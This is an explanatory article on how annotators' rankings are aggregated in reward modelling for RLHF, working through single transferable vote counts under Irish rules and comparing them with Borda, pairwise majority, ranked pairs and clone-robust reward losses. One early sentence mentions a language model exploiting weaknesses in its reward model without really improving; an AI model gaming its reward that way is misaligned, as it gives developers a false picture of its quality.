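# Single transferable vote counting of annotators' rankings in reward modelling, compared with Borda and pairwise aggregation

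## How annotators' rankings become a reward

Reward modelling is one step in training chatbots and other language models. Developers show people several outputs that a model has produced for the same request and ask which they prefer. They use the answers to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any output a numerical score. That score then guides further training of the language model. People often disagree about which output is better, so turning their answers into a score requires some way to settle disagreements, even if nobody deliberately chose one. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, offers many such procedures, including the single transferable vote (STV), which Ireland uses to elect its parliament. Voters rank the candidates, and each ballot counts for one candidate at a time, moving to the voter's next choice when its candidate is eliminated or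 wins with more votes than needed.

In election terms, a response (one output of a model to a given prompt) is a candidate, and an annotator (a person who ranks responses) is a voter. A ballot is one annotator's ranking of the responses to one prompt, best first, and a profile is the set of all ballots cast on one prompt.

### Three steps of training

The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and its standard recipe comes from InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI system. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) began with a model they had already trained on examples of following instructions. A team of about 40 contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The researchers fitted a reward model to these rankings and trained the language model against it. In this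 last step, the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable.

That last step needs a brake. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, point out that a language model in pursuit of reward alone may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses in the reward model without really improving. Developers therefore maximize

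average reward − τ × (divergence from the starting model),

where the divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones and τ sets the price of moving. In the ideal case this has an exact solution, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out: the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/τ). If one response scores a single point above another and τ is 0.2, training multiplies the odds in its favour by about 148. A small error in how the reward model orders two responses can thus become a large one in the finished system.

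RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Human preferences matter most on tasks where nobody can write down a correct answer, and annotators have the most room to differ on those tasks.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

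Preferences come as comparisons and the reward model has to output numbers. The usual bridge between them is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of one response being preferred to another depends only on the difference of their scores. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))).

Equal scores give each response a 50 percent chance. A lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of two gives 88.

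To fit the scores, developers take each comparison in the data and compute the logistic loss,

loss = −log P(preferred response beats rejected response),

and adjust the network to make the average loss small. A comparison that the scores get right by one point costs 0.31. The same comparison costs 1.31 if the scores have it backwards by a point. The network itself is usually a language model with its final output layer removed and a small layer in its place that produces a single number. Only differences enter the formula, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by hand, shifting the scores until their contractors' own model answers averaged zero.

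When annotators disagree, their comparisons push the rewards in opposite directions. Suppose 12 annotators prefer A to B, 11 prefer B to A, and there are no other responses. The loss over the 23 comparisons is smallest when A's reward is higher than B's by log(12/11), or about 0.09 points, at which the formula gives A a 52 percent chance of being preferred. The gap would be the same if all 23 annotators were nearly indifferent and had split 12 to 11 more or less by chance. As Halpern and colleagues describe, the method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. That may be harmless when annotators are judging whether a summary is accurate, but it is harder to defend when two groups want different things. Disagreement is not rare even among screened and trained annotators. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the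 time.

### Splitting a ranking into pairs

The logistic loss takes pairs of responses, so a longer ranking must first be split into pairs. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, since each response is compared with the K − 1 others and each pair is counted once. The ballot A, B, C yields three pairs: A over B, A over C and B over C. Four responses yield six pairs and nine yield 36, so ranking is an efficient way to gather comparisons.

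Pairs from one ballot are far from independent, though. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one large dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass, because each of the K responses in a ranking could appear in K − 1 separate updates. They got better results by keeping all the pairs from one ranking in a single update and dividing the pairs' total loss by K(K − 1)/2. The division also stops a prompt with nine responses from outweighing a prompt with four.

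Rankings are usually split into pairs, but a reward model can also be trained on whole rankings. Lambert describes a loss, used for the Starling models, that treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of K responses, then the best of those remaining, and so on. With two responses, it reduces to Bradley–Terry. Once the pairs from many annotators are pooled, nobody can tell whether the person who ranked A over B also ranked C over A. STV needs this information because it transfers votes according to each annotator's ranking.

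The reward model is trained on pooled pairwise comparisons, without an explicit vote count. Under idealized conditions, minimizing the loss produces scores that order responses by the Borda count, a classical voting rule. To use another rule, a developer would have to apply it to each profile of rankings before training and fit the reward model to the result.

### One profile, several outcomes

The rules do differ, and a small example is enough to show it. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give a profile of 23 ballots on three options. Read as annotators ranking three responses, it looks like this:

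| Annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Plurality counts first places and ignores the rest of the ballot. B wins with 9, ahead of A with 8 and C with 6.

The Borda score gives a response one point for every response ranked below it on each ballot. C collects 25 points, B 24 and A 20. C wins despite having the fewest first places because 13 annotators put it second.

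Pairwise majority compares responses two at a time, and the one that more annotators rank higher wins. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. A response that beats every other is a Condorcet winner. None exists here because the majorities form a cycle, even though each annotator's ranking is consistent. Ranked pairs, a rule designed for such cases, locks in the majorities from strongest to weakest and skips any that would close a cycle. Here it locks in C over A and B over C, skips A over B, and ranks the responses B, C, A.

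Single-seat STV, also known as instant-runoff voting, counts each ballot for its highest-ranked remaining response. If no response has a majority, the one with the fewest votes is eliminated and its ballots move to their next remaining choice. C is eliminated first, with 6 votes. Four of its ballots move to A and two to B, so A wins by 12 to 11.

The response with the lowest Borda score wins under STV, which eliminates the Borda winner first. Conitzer and colleagues chose these ballots to make the rules disagree, and one annotator switching from A to B in the final round would reverse the STV result. The example shows that the choice of rule can change the winner, but finding out how often it does with real annotators and responses would require data.

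### Winner, ranking, score

These rules also produce different kinds of output. The textbook term for a rule that returns a winner is "social choice function", and the term for one that returns a full ranking is "social welfare function", as in *Aggregation*, a Stanford course chapter on combining preferences. Plurality and STV are designed to fill seats, so they naturally return a winner. STV can also give a ranking if the order of elimination is read backwards, which gives A, B, C in the example. Borda scoring gives each response a number as well as a rank.

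A reward model needs numbers too, but Borda's 25, 24 and 20 would not be enough, because they score only three particular texts. During training the language model will write new texts that no annotator has seen, and the reward model must score those as well. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares this to an election that measures the merit of its candidates and of any new candidate who might appear later. No voting rule does this, but the reward model's network does, because it scores every text with the same parameters. What it learns from the ranked responses therefore carries over, well or badly, to the others. Halpern and colleagues note that the scores must also generalize to prompts outside the training data and to people who never annotated anything.

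That limits what a voting rule can do. It cannot replace the reward model. It can be applied to the ballots before the loss is computed, to decide which labels the network learns from, and it can influence unseen responses only through those labels. Dai and Fleisig treat aggregation and generalization as separate problems and observe that RLHF research has concentrated almost entirely on generalization.

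### How this differs from an election

Ranking model responses differs from a public election in two practical ways that bear on the choice of counting rule. First, every prompt brings a new set of candidates, so the 33,000 training prompts for the InstructGPT reward model amount to 33,000 small elections. Second, the developer draws the candidates from a model, and the draw can leave out responses that some annotators would have chosen, which no counting rule can correct. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) sampled sets of four responses from each of 21 language models in the ordinary way. On average, only 15 percent of the sets contained even one response in line with traditional values, as defined by a standard survey of world values. The figure rose to 60 percent when the researchers asked a model to write four responses reflecting diverse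 values.

The other difference is the number of voters, which is in the thousands for elections and a handful at best for most prompts in preference datasets. In the MultiPref dataset, four people judged each comparison. *ResponseRank* (2025) kept one of the four judgments at random for its reward-modelling experiments, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". The experiments in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) required at least two independent judgments of every response, a condition that many open datasets fail because each annotator rates a separate batch. The collection that Zhang and colleagues released is unusual in having at least ten annotators on more than 2,500 of its prompts.

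Every rule above picks the top response when there is only one ballot, and reduces to a simple majority when there are only two responses. Much current data fits one of these cases. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) recounts how early work on language models asked people to pick the best of four responses and later work moved to pairs. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest recent human datasets, which also uses pairs. NVIDIA collected three to five judgments on each pair, averaged the three that agreed best, and discarded pairs on which even those three were far apart. This is a sensible way to catch careless work, but it also removes much of the disagreement that a voting rule would handle.

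The choice of rule can therefore matter only where several annotators rank three or more responses to the same prompt. Some data of this kind exist, though not much, and developers could collect more. Whether that would be worth the expense depends partly on whether different counting rules, applied to the same ballots, would reward different responses.

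## The Irish count, worked on ranked responses

Single transferable vote (STV) is a family of counting procedures that differ mainly in what they do with a winner's surplus votes. These differences can change who wins, so any proposal to use STV on annotators' rankings has to specify the version. Ireland's version suits a worked example because the law covers every step, including the drawing of lots. The Irish Statute Book's *Electoral Act, 1992* (1992) contains the rules for electing the Dáil, the lower house of parliament. In August 2025, the Irish Statute Book's list of amendments showed no change since 2001 to the steps that decide who wins. Some provisions only determine which candidates can reclaim their election expenses, so they don't apply to responses.

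Suppose 55 annotators have ranked five responses, A to E, and a developer wants to select three of them.

| Annotators | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | A | D | E | C | B |
| 12 | B | E | D | C | A |
| 10 | C | B | E | D | A |
| 9 | D | C | E | B | A |
| 4 | E | B | D | C | A |
| 2 | E | C | D | B | A |

These ballots are a textbook example usually credited to the mathematician Joseph Malkevitch, and the credit looks right. In *Who Should Win This Election*, Malkevitch (1999) set students an exercise with 55 ballots on five choices. The American Mathematical Society's *Voting and Elections* describes a 55-voter election in which five counting methods produce five different winners, as they do with the ballots above.

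### First preferences and the quota

Counting begins with first preferences. A has 18 votes, B 12, C 10, D 9 and E 6. The returning officer, the official in charge of the count, then calculates the quota, the number of votes that secures a seat:

quota = valid ballots / (seats + 1) + 1, ignoring any fraction.

With 55 ballots and three seats, the quota is 14, the next whole number above 55/4 (13.75). This is the smallest whole number of votes that at most three responses can reach, since four responses with 14 votes each would need 56 ballots, while four with 13 would need only 52. The quota stays the same for the rest of the count.

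With 18 first preferences, A has passed the quota of 14 and takes the first seat, although the other 37 annotators all rank it last. The count has used only first preferences so far. A count for several seats is meant to give each sizeable group, such as these 18 of the 55 annotators, a winner of its own. A developer who wanted responses that most annotators could accept would find this result strange.

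### Passing on a surplus

A needs only 14 of its 18 votes. The other four are its surplus and would have no further effect if they stayed with A. The Irish rules transfer a surplus to voters' next choices, but only if it could make a difference. According to the Department of Housing, Planning & Local Government's *A Guide to Ireland’s PR-STV Voting System*, a surplus must be transferred if it is large enough to bring the highest remaining candidate up to the quota or the lowest level with the one above. B is two votes short of the quota and E is three behind D, so a surplus of four is enough for both.

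The test depends only on the size of the surplus, not on where the votes will go. The positions of B and E made the transfer compulsory, but they gain nothing from it because all 18 of A's ballots name D next.

When there is more than one surplus, the returning officer transfers the largest first. If the largest is too small to pass the test alone, the officer applies the test to the combined total. The officer repeats this after every count, so a surplus that is not transferred at one stage can be transferred at a later one. Under the 1992 text, the officer "need not necessarily" transfer a surplus that failed the test. An amendment in the Irish Statute Book changed this to "shall not", which makes the rule easier to program because it removes the officer's discretion.

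The officer next sorts the winner's ballots into piles by next available preference, skipping any candidate who already has a seat or has left the count. A ballot is transferable if it names someone still in the running. When there are more transferable ballots than surplus votes, each pile gives up the same proportion:

ballots moved from a pile = ballots in the pile × surplus / all transferable ballots.

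In the department's illustration, a candidate has a surplus of four and eight transferable ballots, six naming one rival and two naming another. The transfer ratio is 4/8, or one half, so three ballots go to the first rival and one to the second. In the 55-ballot count, A's 18 ballots form a single pile, and 18 × 4/18 = 4 of them go to D. D rises from 9 to 13 and A keeps 14.

The formula rarely gives whole numbers. Suppose that 11 of A's ballots had named D next, five B and two E. D would be due 2.44 votes, B 1.11 and E 0.44. Rounding down allocates only three of the four votes, and under the Electoral Act the fourth goes to the pile with the largest fraction. D and E tie here, because 44/18 and 8/18 both leave a remainder of 0.44, so the vote goes to the larger pile, which is D's. D receives three ballots, B one and E none. The effect would be negligible in a constituency of 60,000 voters,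 but with 18 ballots the rounding leaves two annotators with no share in the surplus.

When annotators leave some responses unranked, a winner may have fewer transferable ballots than surplus votes. All the transferable ballots then move, and enough non-transferable ones leave the count to bring the winner down to the quota. This never happens when every annotator ranks every response, because a complete ballot always has a next choice while any response is still in the running. Equal rankings are a bigger difficulty, because the Electoral Act makes a ballot non-transferable from the point where two candidates share the next preference or the voter has skipped a number. A developer whose annotators could mark two responses as equally good would have to forbid ties, break them, or accept that some ballots would drop out early.

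### Eliminating the lowest response

After A's surplus has moved, A has 14 votes, D 13, B 12, C 10 and E 6. Two seats are still open, no remaining response has reached the quota, and there is no surplus left to transfer. In this situation the returning officer eliminates the candidate with the fewest votes and transfers all of that candidate's ballots, so no transfer ratio is needed. E is therefore eliminated. Four of its ballots go to B, which rises to 16 and takes the second seat, and two go to C, which rises to 12.

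The Electoral Act requires the officer to eliminate the lowest two or more candidates together if their combined votes, plus any surplus not yet transferred, come to less than the next candidate's total. Even if one of them received all the others' votes and the surplus, it would still have fewer than the next candidate. The rule did not apply to E and C, whose 6 and 10 votes together exceeded B's 12.

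The shortcut saves labour without changing who wins, but it can hide the elimination order. Suppose the three lowest responses had 2, 3 and 4 votes and the next had 10. All three would be eliminated together. If they were eliminated one at a time, the lowest response's 2 votes might move to the response with 3, lifting it to 5 and above the response with 4. A developer using the elimination order as a ranking would have to eliminate responses one at a time.

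### The last parcel and the last seat

One seat remains, with D on 13 votes and C on 12, and B has a surplus of two. The law can let a candidate win without reaching the quota. Under the Electoral Act, the remaining candidates all win when there are exactly as many of them as open seats. A candidate also wins the last seat with more votes than all the other remaining candidates and any waiting surplus combined. The Irish Statute Book's *Electoral (Amendment) Act, 2001* (2001) added the case where there is one more candidate than open seats and the lowest could not catch the next lowest even with every waiting surplus. C could catch D, since 12 plus 2 is 14, so B's surplus must be transferred.

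B's votes arrived in two batches, 12 as first preferences and four from E. When a winner has received transfers, the officer examines only the last batch, or parcel, which carried the winner over the quota. The four ballots in B's last parcel rank E, B, D, C, A. E has been eliminated and B is already elected, so D is the next available preference on all four. Two of them transfer to D, which finishes on 15 votes.

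| Response | First preferences | After A's surplus | After E's elimination | After B's surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **18** | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| B | 12 | 12 | **16** | 14 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| D | 9 | 13 | 13 | **15** |
| E | 6 | 6 | out | out |

Bold marks the point at which a response wins its seat. The winners are A, B and D.

The last-parcel rule made no difference this time, because B's 12 original supporters also prefer D to C. It would have made a difference if the four annotators in B's last parcel had ranked C above D. B's two surplus votes would then have gone to C, giving it 14 votes to D's 13, and the original supporters' ballots would have played no part in the transfer. Sharing the surplus equally across all 16 ballots would instead have given D one and a half votes and C half a vote, and D would have won.

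If the annotators had instead ranked only E and B on the same four ballots, B's last parcel would contain no transferable ballots, and B's two surplus votes would leave the count. D would then take the last seat with 13 votes, one short of the quota, because C, with 12, could not catch up.

The count used 83 of the 275 entries on the annotators' ballots: all 55 first preferences, the second preferences of the 24 annotators who began with A or E, and the third preferences of four of those 24. It used only the first preferences of the 31 annotators who began with B, C or D, so they could have put their other four responses in any order and the same three responses would have won. Borda scoring uses every position on every ballot, so changing which response is in fourth place always changes the scores.

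### When the order of a pile decides a seat

The Irish procedure moves whole ballots. When only part of a pile can move, the law requires taking the ballots "last filed". Under another provision of the Act (Irish Statute Book), transferred ballots go on top of the receiving candidate's existing pile. The ballots that move are therefore the ones added to the pile most recently, for whatever reason.

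This could not matter in the example above, because the 18 ballots in A's pile were identical, and so were the four in B's last parcel. It can matter when ballots agree on the next choice and disagree further down. Here is a smaller profile, made up to show the problem, with 29 annotators, four responses and two seats:

| Annotators | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | P | Q | R | S |
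| 7 | P | Q | S | R |
| 1 | Q | R | S | P |
| 7 | R | S | Q | P |
| 7 | S | R | Q | P |

P has 14 votes, four more than the quota of 10, so it takes a seat and its four surplus votes all go to Q. Q then has five votes, fewer than R and S, which have seven each, so Q is eliminated. Q's one original ballot goes to R. The four ballots that came from P go to R or S according to their third preferences, which are not used in the formula for dividing a surplus.

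R wins the second seat by 12 to 7 if all four favour R, and S wins it by 11 to 8 if all four favour S. Both results are correct counts of the same 29 rankings. If the order of P's pile is random, S wins about 28 percent of the time and R wins the rest.

In an Irish election, staff mix all the papers before sorting them, so the selection is roughly random, and in a large election it also tends to be representative. If every number in the small profile were multiplied by 100, the chance of S winning would fall below one in a million, because a sample of several hundred ballots would almost certainly contain nearly equal numbers of R and S supporters. Real contests can be much closer than this, and election data would be needed to tell how often the order has affected them. Annotator panels have only a few ballots per prompt, and their rankings sit in a file whose order is probably not random.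 If the rows are sorted by annotator or by date, taking the last-filed ballots consistently favours the same people.

### Fractional transfers

The alternative is to move all the ballots at a reduced value. J. B. Gregory of Melbourne proposed this in 1880, and it is now called the Gregory method. In the small profile, each of P's 14 ballots would transfer 4/14 of a vote to Q and leave the rest with P. Q would again have five votes and be eliminated. Seven of the fractional ballots would then add two votes to R, and the other seven would add two to S. With Q's own ballot, R would finish on 10 and S on 9, whatever the order of the pile.

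Ireland also uses fractional transfers, in elections to 43 of the 60 seats in its upper house, the Seanad. *How the Seanad is Elected* (2024), from the Department of Housing, Local Government and Heritage, describes the method. The voters are about 1,000 members of parliament and local councillors, and the department's guide to the voting system notes that the counting rules were adapted for this small electorate. Each ballot starts with a value of 1,000, and the officer calculates the quota from the total value instead of the number of ballots. With a total value of 900,000 and five seats, the quota is 150,001. When a candidate is eliminated, their ballots transfer at the value they had when the candidate received them.

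Applied to the 55 ballots, these rules give a total value of 55,000 and a quota of 13,751. A has 18,000 and passes on 4,249, which takes D to 13,249. E's elimination then lifts B to 16,000 and C to 12,000. B's surplus of 2,249 brings D to 15,498, leaving out small losses from rounding. The winners are still A, B and D. The quota is lower than the whole-ballot equivalent of 14,000, since smaller units make less rounding necessary. (The Seanad also guarantees a minimum number of seats to each of two groups of nominees, a rule with no obvious use here.)

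A count that uses fractional transfers still needs a rule for which of a winner's ballots share in the surplus. Tasmania uses the last-parcel rule, so the four annotators who could give C the last seat in the altered example could also do so under Tasmania's system. "Inclusive" versions use all the ballots the winner holds. The Australian Senate transfers them all at the same value, which can increase the weight of a ballot that arrived as a small fraction. A weighted version avoids this by reducing every ballot's current value in the same proportion.

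B. L. Meek extended the idea in 1969 with a method now used in some New Zealand local elections. Each winner has a keep value, the share of every incoming vote that it retains. If A keeps 14/18 of each vote, a ballot that ranks A, then D, gives about 0.78 of a vote to A and 0.22 to D. If D then wins with a keep value of 0.9, D retains 0.20 and passes the other 0.02 to the next choice. The computer adjusts the keep values repeatedly until each winner holds exactly a quota, and it lowers the quota when ballots run out of choices. The arithmetic is tedious by hand, which is a good reason to avoid the method with paper ballots, but annotators' rankings are already on a computer. A developer who wants to select several responses therefore has little reason to copy the Dáil's whole-ballot transfers, and the Seanad's method is the closer precedent for a small electorate.

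### Ties

No ties arose among the 55 ballots, but they would be common with a handful of annotators. When two candidates are tied for last place, Irish law requires the returning officer to eliminate the one with fewer first preferences. If those are equal, the officer goes back to the earliest count at which the candidates' totals differed and eliminates whoever had fewer votes then. If the totals never differed, the officer writes the names on slips of paper, folds and mixes them, and draws one. The officer uses the same sequence to order equal surpluses, transferring the stronger candidate's first.

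These steps help only if there are earlier counts to compare. Suppose five annotators rank four responses for a single seat, and first preferences split two, one, one and one. Three responses are tied for last and there is no earlier count, so the one to eliminate is drawn by lot. If each annotator's first choice were random, this would happen on 23 percent of prompts, and on those prompts chance would help decide which response the reward model learns to prefer. Two responses with no first preferences cause less trouble, because their combined total is zero and the rule on joint elimination removes them together.

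### One seat

When there is only one seat, the quota is half the valid ballots plus one, ignoring any fraction. This is a bare majority, or 28 of 55 ballots. The count ends when a response reaches the quota, so no surplus is transferred. The last-parcel rule, the ratio, the rounding and the choice between whole and fractional ballots therefore do not apply. Only elimination and transfer at full value remain, as in the earlier 23-ballot example. The order of the ballots in the file can no longer affect the result, though a tie may still have to be decided by lot.

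Ireland already uses the single transferable vote for elections with one winner. The Electoral Commission's *Ireland's voting system* lists presidential and mayoral elections alongside the multi-seat contests. If voters leave some candidates unranked, the winner may finish below the quota because too many ballots have run out of choices. When annotators rank every response, each ballot still counts for one of the last two responses.

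On the same 55 ballots, however, single-seat STV elects C, which won none of the three seats. Stopping the three-seat count early would therefore not give the single-seat winner.

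## The same ballots counted by different rules

### Five rules, five winners

With one seat to fill on the 55 ballots, plurality elects A. A runoff between A and B, the two responses with the most first places, elects B. Single-seat STV elects C, Borda scoring elects D, and pairwise majority elects E.

| Response | First places | Borda score | Rivals beaten by pairwise majority | Place in STV order |
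|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **18** | 72 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 12 | 101 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 10 | 107 | 2 | **1** |
| D | 9 | **136** | 3 | 4 |
| E | 6 | 134 | **4** | 5 |

Ranking the responses by first places gives exactly the reverse of their order by pairwise majorities. A has the most first places but loses to each of the others by 37 to 18. E has the fewest and beats all the others, though it beats D by only 28 to 27. D's Borda score is only two points higher than E's.

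The STV count goes like this:

| Response | First preferences | After E goes out | After D goes out | After B goes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| B | 12 | 16 | 16 | out |
| C | 10 | 12 | 21 | **37** |
| D | 9 | 9 | out | out |
| E | 6 | out | out | out |

D's nine ballots all rank C next, which moves C from third place to first. B then has the fewest votes, and its 16 ballots go to C because E and D, ranked above C, have already been eliminated.

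STV eliminates the Condorcet winner first and the Borda winner second. The response it elects would lose head to head to D by 43 to 12 and to E by 36 to 19. It does avoid electing A, which loses to every other response. STV never elects such a response when rankings are complete, because the winner has to beat at least one opponent head to head.

Reversing the STV elimination order gives the ranking C, A, B, D, E. The pairwise majorities give E, D, C, B, A. Both rankings place C above A and B, but they order the other eight of the ten pairs differently. The 55 ballots contain 550 comparisons, ten from each annotator, and the STV ranking matches 236 of them, or 43 percent. A random ranking would match half on average. The pairwise ranking matches 356 and the Borda ranking 355.

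### Why the compromise goes out first

All 55 annotators rank E in their top three. D is in the top three on 45 ballots, and every other response is in the top three on at most 26. But only six annotators rank E first, and STV's first elimination depends only on first places.

STV uses a lower preference only after every response ranked above it has left the count. The 12 annotators who rank B first all rank E second, but B is the last response eliminated, two rounds after E, so their ballots never transfer to E. D has the most second places, 18, all from annotators who rank A first. Because A survives to the final round, STV never uses the lower preferences on those ballots.

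C can win when there is one seat but lose when there are three, because A's surplus votes save D from elimination in the three-seat count. With one seat, there is no surplus to transfer, so D is eliminated and its nine ballots put C in the lead.

A method that eliminates responses one at a time can still elect the compromise. The American Mathematical Society column describes one that removes the response with the lowest Borda score, recalculates the scores and repeats. On the 55 ballots it removes A, B, C and D in that order and elects E. It can never remove a Condorcet winner, because a response that beats each rival on more than half the ballots always has an above-average Borda score. STV measures support by first places alone, so it can remove a Condorcet winner.

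The same emphasis on first places shows up in real rankings. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) treats 54 Atari games as voters, each ranking eight game-playing AI systems by their scores. All nine voting rules tested chose the Condorcet winner, but they placed a system called A3C differently. A3C had the best score in many games, and it came second under plurality, third under STV, fourth under ranked pairs and fifth under Borda. The rules disagreed much less here than on the 55 ballots.

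Some developers might prefer a rule that doesn't favour compromises. As Halpern and colleagues explain, Borda scoring tends to pick a response that no group strongly objects to, and critics have long complained that this rewards blandness over distinctive responses that some people love and others hate. A rule that demands first-choice support could correct for that, but STV doesn't do it well here. C wins because of the order in which its rivals are eliminated, even though it has fewer first places than A or B and 34 of the 55 annotators rank it fourth out of five.

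### Near-copies of a response

STV has a clearer advantage when several responses say nearly the same thing. This happens often because a language model asked the same question many times tends to give a few basic answers in different words. Halpern and colleagues note that the number of versions of each answer depends on sampling and filtering as well as on what people prefer. Ideally, that number would not affect which answer wins.

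In *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, the economist Nicolaus Tideman (1987) recalls running for class treasurer at the age of 12 against a girl named Michelle. He nominated her best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If Charlotte's supporters had all voted for Michelle instead, he would have lost by 23 to 13.

Tideman calls a set of candidates clones if no voter ranks anyone outside the set between them or level with any of them. A rule is independent of clones if removing one clone never changes whether the winner comes from the set or, when an outsider wins, which outsider it is. Plurality fails this test because clones split the vote, as Michelle and Charlotte did.

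Borda scoring fails differently because a copy can help the original. Suppose every annotator ranks a copy of E directly below E. Each response then gains one point on every ballot that places it above the copy. E gains 55 points and D gains 27, so E now wins by 189 to 163, although no annotator has changed how they rank D and E. STV still elects C, because the copy has no first preferences and STV eliminates it without changing any other response's total.

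That result depends on everyone preferring the original to the copy. If the annotators were evenly split between the two, E would gain only 27 or 28 points and D would stay ahead. A copy of some other response can change the winner however the annotators order it and the original. If each annotator ranks a copy of B directly above or below B, E gains 33 points, because 33 annotators prefer it to B, and D gains 29, so E wins by 167 to 165. With five copies of B, ranked in random order among themselves, C would overtake both D and E, because it beats B by a larger margin than either of them does. The annotators would then be ranking ten responses, six of them versions of B. A model that often repeats one answer could plausibly produce such a sample.

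Other ways of awarding points by position don't solve the problem. Goto (2026), in *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance*, studies how the effect of a copy depends on whether voters rank it above or below the original. When voters differ on this, only a trivial points rule resists copies in general.

Tideman proved that single-seat STV is independent of clones. Voters rank clones next to each other, so when one clone is eliminated, its ballots move to another clone if any remain. The last clone therefore holds exactly the votes it would have held if it had been the only one from the start, and the rest of the count is the same. (Ties need extra care.) Freeman, Brill and Conitzer add that, among rules that repeatedly eliminate the response with the lowest score by position, STV is the only one with an independence-of-clones property, so the Borda elimination method that rescued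 E does not have it.

The proof covers the winner but not the full ranking. If every annotator ranks a copy of C directly below C, the copy has no first preferences and is eliminated first. Reversing the elimination order then puts C at the top and its copy at the bottom, so a reward model trained on that ranking would get opposite labels for two nearly identical texts. Splitting C's first preferences evenly between the two wouldn't help, because one version would still be eliminated with five votes, before E with six. Lanctot and colleagues do not list STV as clone-consistent in their table of voting rules. This contradicts Tideman's result for the winner but is defensible for the full rankings they compute.

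Ranked pairs also resists clones, provided it breaks ties suitably. Tideman invented it because he wanted a clone-resistant rule that would also elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. He considered STV's failure to do so a serious shortcoming. On the 55 ballots, ranked pairs elects E with or without the copies. A developer whose only concern is near-copies therefore has no particular reason to choose STV.

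### When some annotators separate the copies

Real annotators will sometimes rank another response between two versions of the same answer. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, shows that even a few such ballots can be enough to break the protection. His proof uses profiles like this one, with 45 annotators and four responses:

| Annotators | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
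| 10 | W | X | Y | Z |
| 10 | X | W | Y | Z |
| 10 | Z | W | X | Y |
| 11 | Y | Z | W | X |
| 2 | W | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | X | Z | W | Y |

All but four annotators rank W and X next to each other. Under STV, Z is eliminated first with 10 votes, then Y, and W beats X by 33 to 12. Without X in the sample, W starts with 22 votes, Z with 12 and Y with 11, so Y is eliminated first and Z beats W by 23 to 22. The result changes because the last two annotators in the table rank X first and Z second. Their votes stay with X when it is present, but without X they go to Z and prevent it from being eliminated first.

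Removing W instead of X also makes Z the winner. The same thing can happen with four or more responses, no matter how small the share of annotators who separate the pair. It can also happen under ranked pairs.

Delemazure also measured how the rules behave on rankings of AI-written text. The data came from 2,581 groups of five people, whose members each ranked four statements that a language model had written from the group's own opinions. These rankings resemble annotators' ballots fairly closely. In 36.5 percent of the groups, all five people ranked the same pair of statements next to each other, compared with about 17 percent expected from random rankings.

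The next table gives the share of pairs for which removing either statement would have left the outcome intact.

| Rule | All five people rank the pair together | One of the five separates the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Single-seat STV | 100% | 85% |
| Ranked pairs | 100% | 83% |
| Borda | 91% | 71% |
| Plurality | 91% | 73% |

STV and ranked pairs keep much of their advantage when the copies are inexact, and they perform about equally well. Borda scoring handles most exact copies well, so it is less fragile than it might seem from the constructed examples.

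### Correcting the reward model instead

Developers can also deal with near-copies inside the loss, without holding a vote. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) require that when a new response is close enough to an existing one, the two receive nearly equal rewards and all other rewards stay nearly the same. They prove that the standard Bradley–Terry fit does not meet this requirement, even when the exact share of people who prefer one response to the other is known for every pair.

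Their solution gives less weight to responses that resemble others. Each response becomes a point in a space of text features, usually an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. The weight w of a response is the fraction of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the sample. When a near-copy arrives, it takes most of its share from the response it resembles. The loss multiplies each comparison by both weights:

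loss = −Σ w(A) w(B) × (share preferring A to B) × log P(A preferred to B) + a penalty on large rewards,

where the sum covers every ordered pair of responses. The fitted rewards then follow a weighted Borda score, in which beating B counts in proportion to B's weight. If B and its copy shared the weight of a single response in the earlier example, D would again lead E by 136 to 134.

Procaccia and colleagues tried this on one prompt, "Describe Paris". They used GPT-4o mini to write the descriptions and simulate three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A standard reward model gave the highest average reward to romance on the original data, and to art after the researchers added near-copies. The weighted version gave each topic about the same reward on both datasets. The test shows that copies can change which topic a trained reward model scores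 highest, but they caution that it doesn't show how common the problem is, and that ordinary descriptions of Paris may not fall into such distinct groups.

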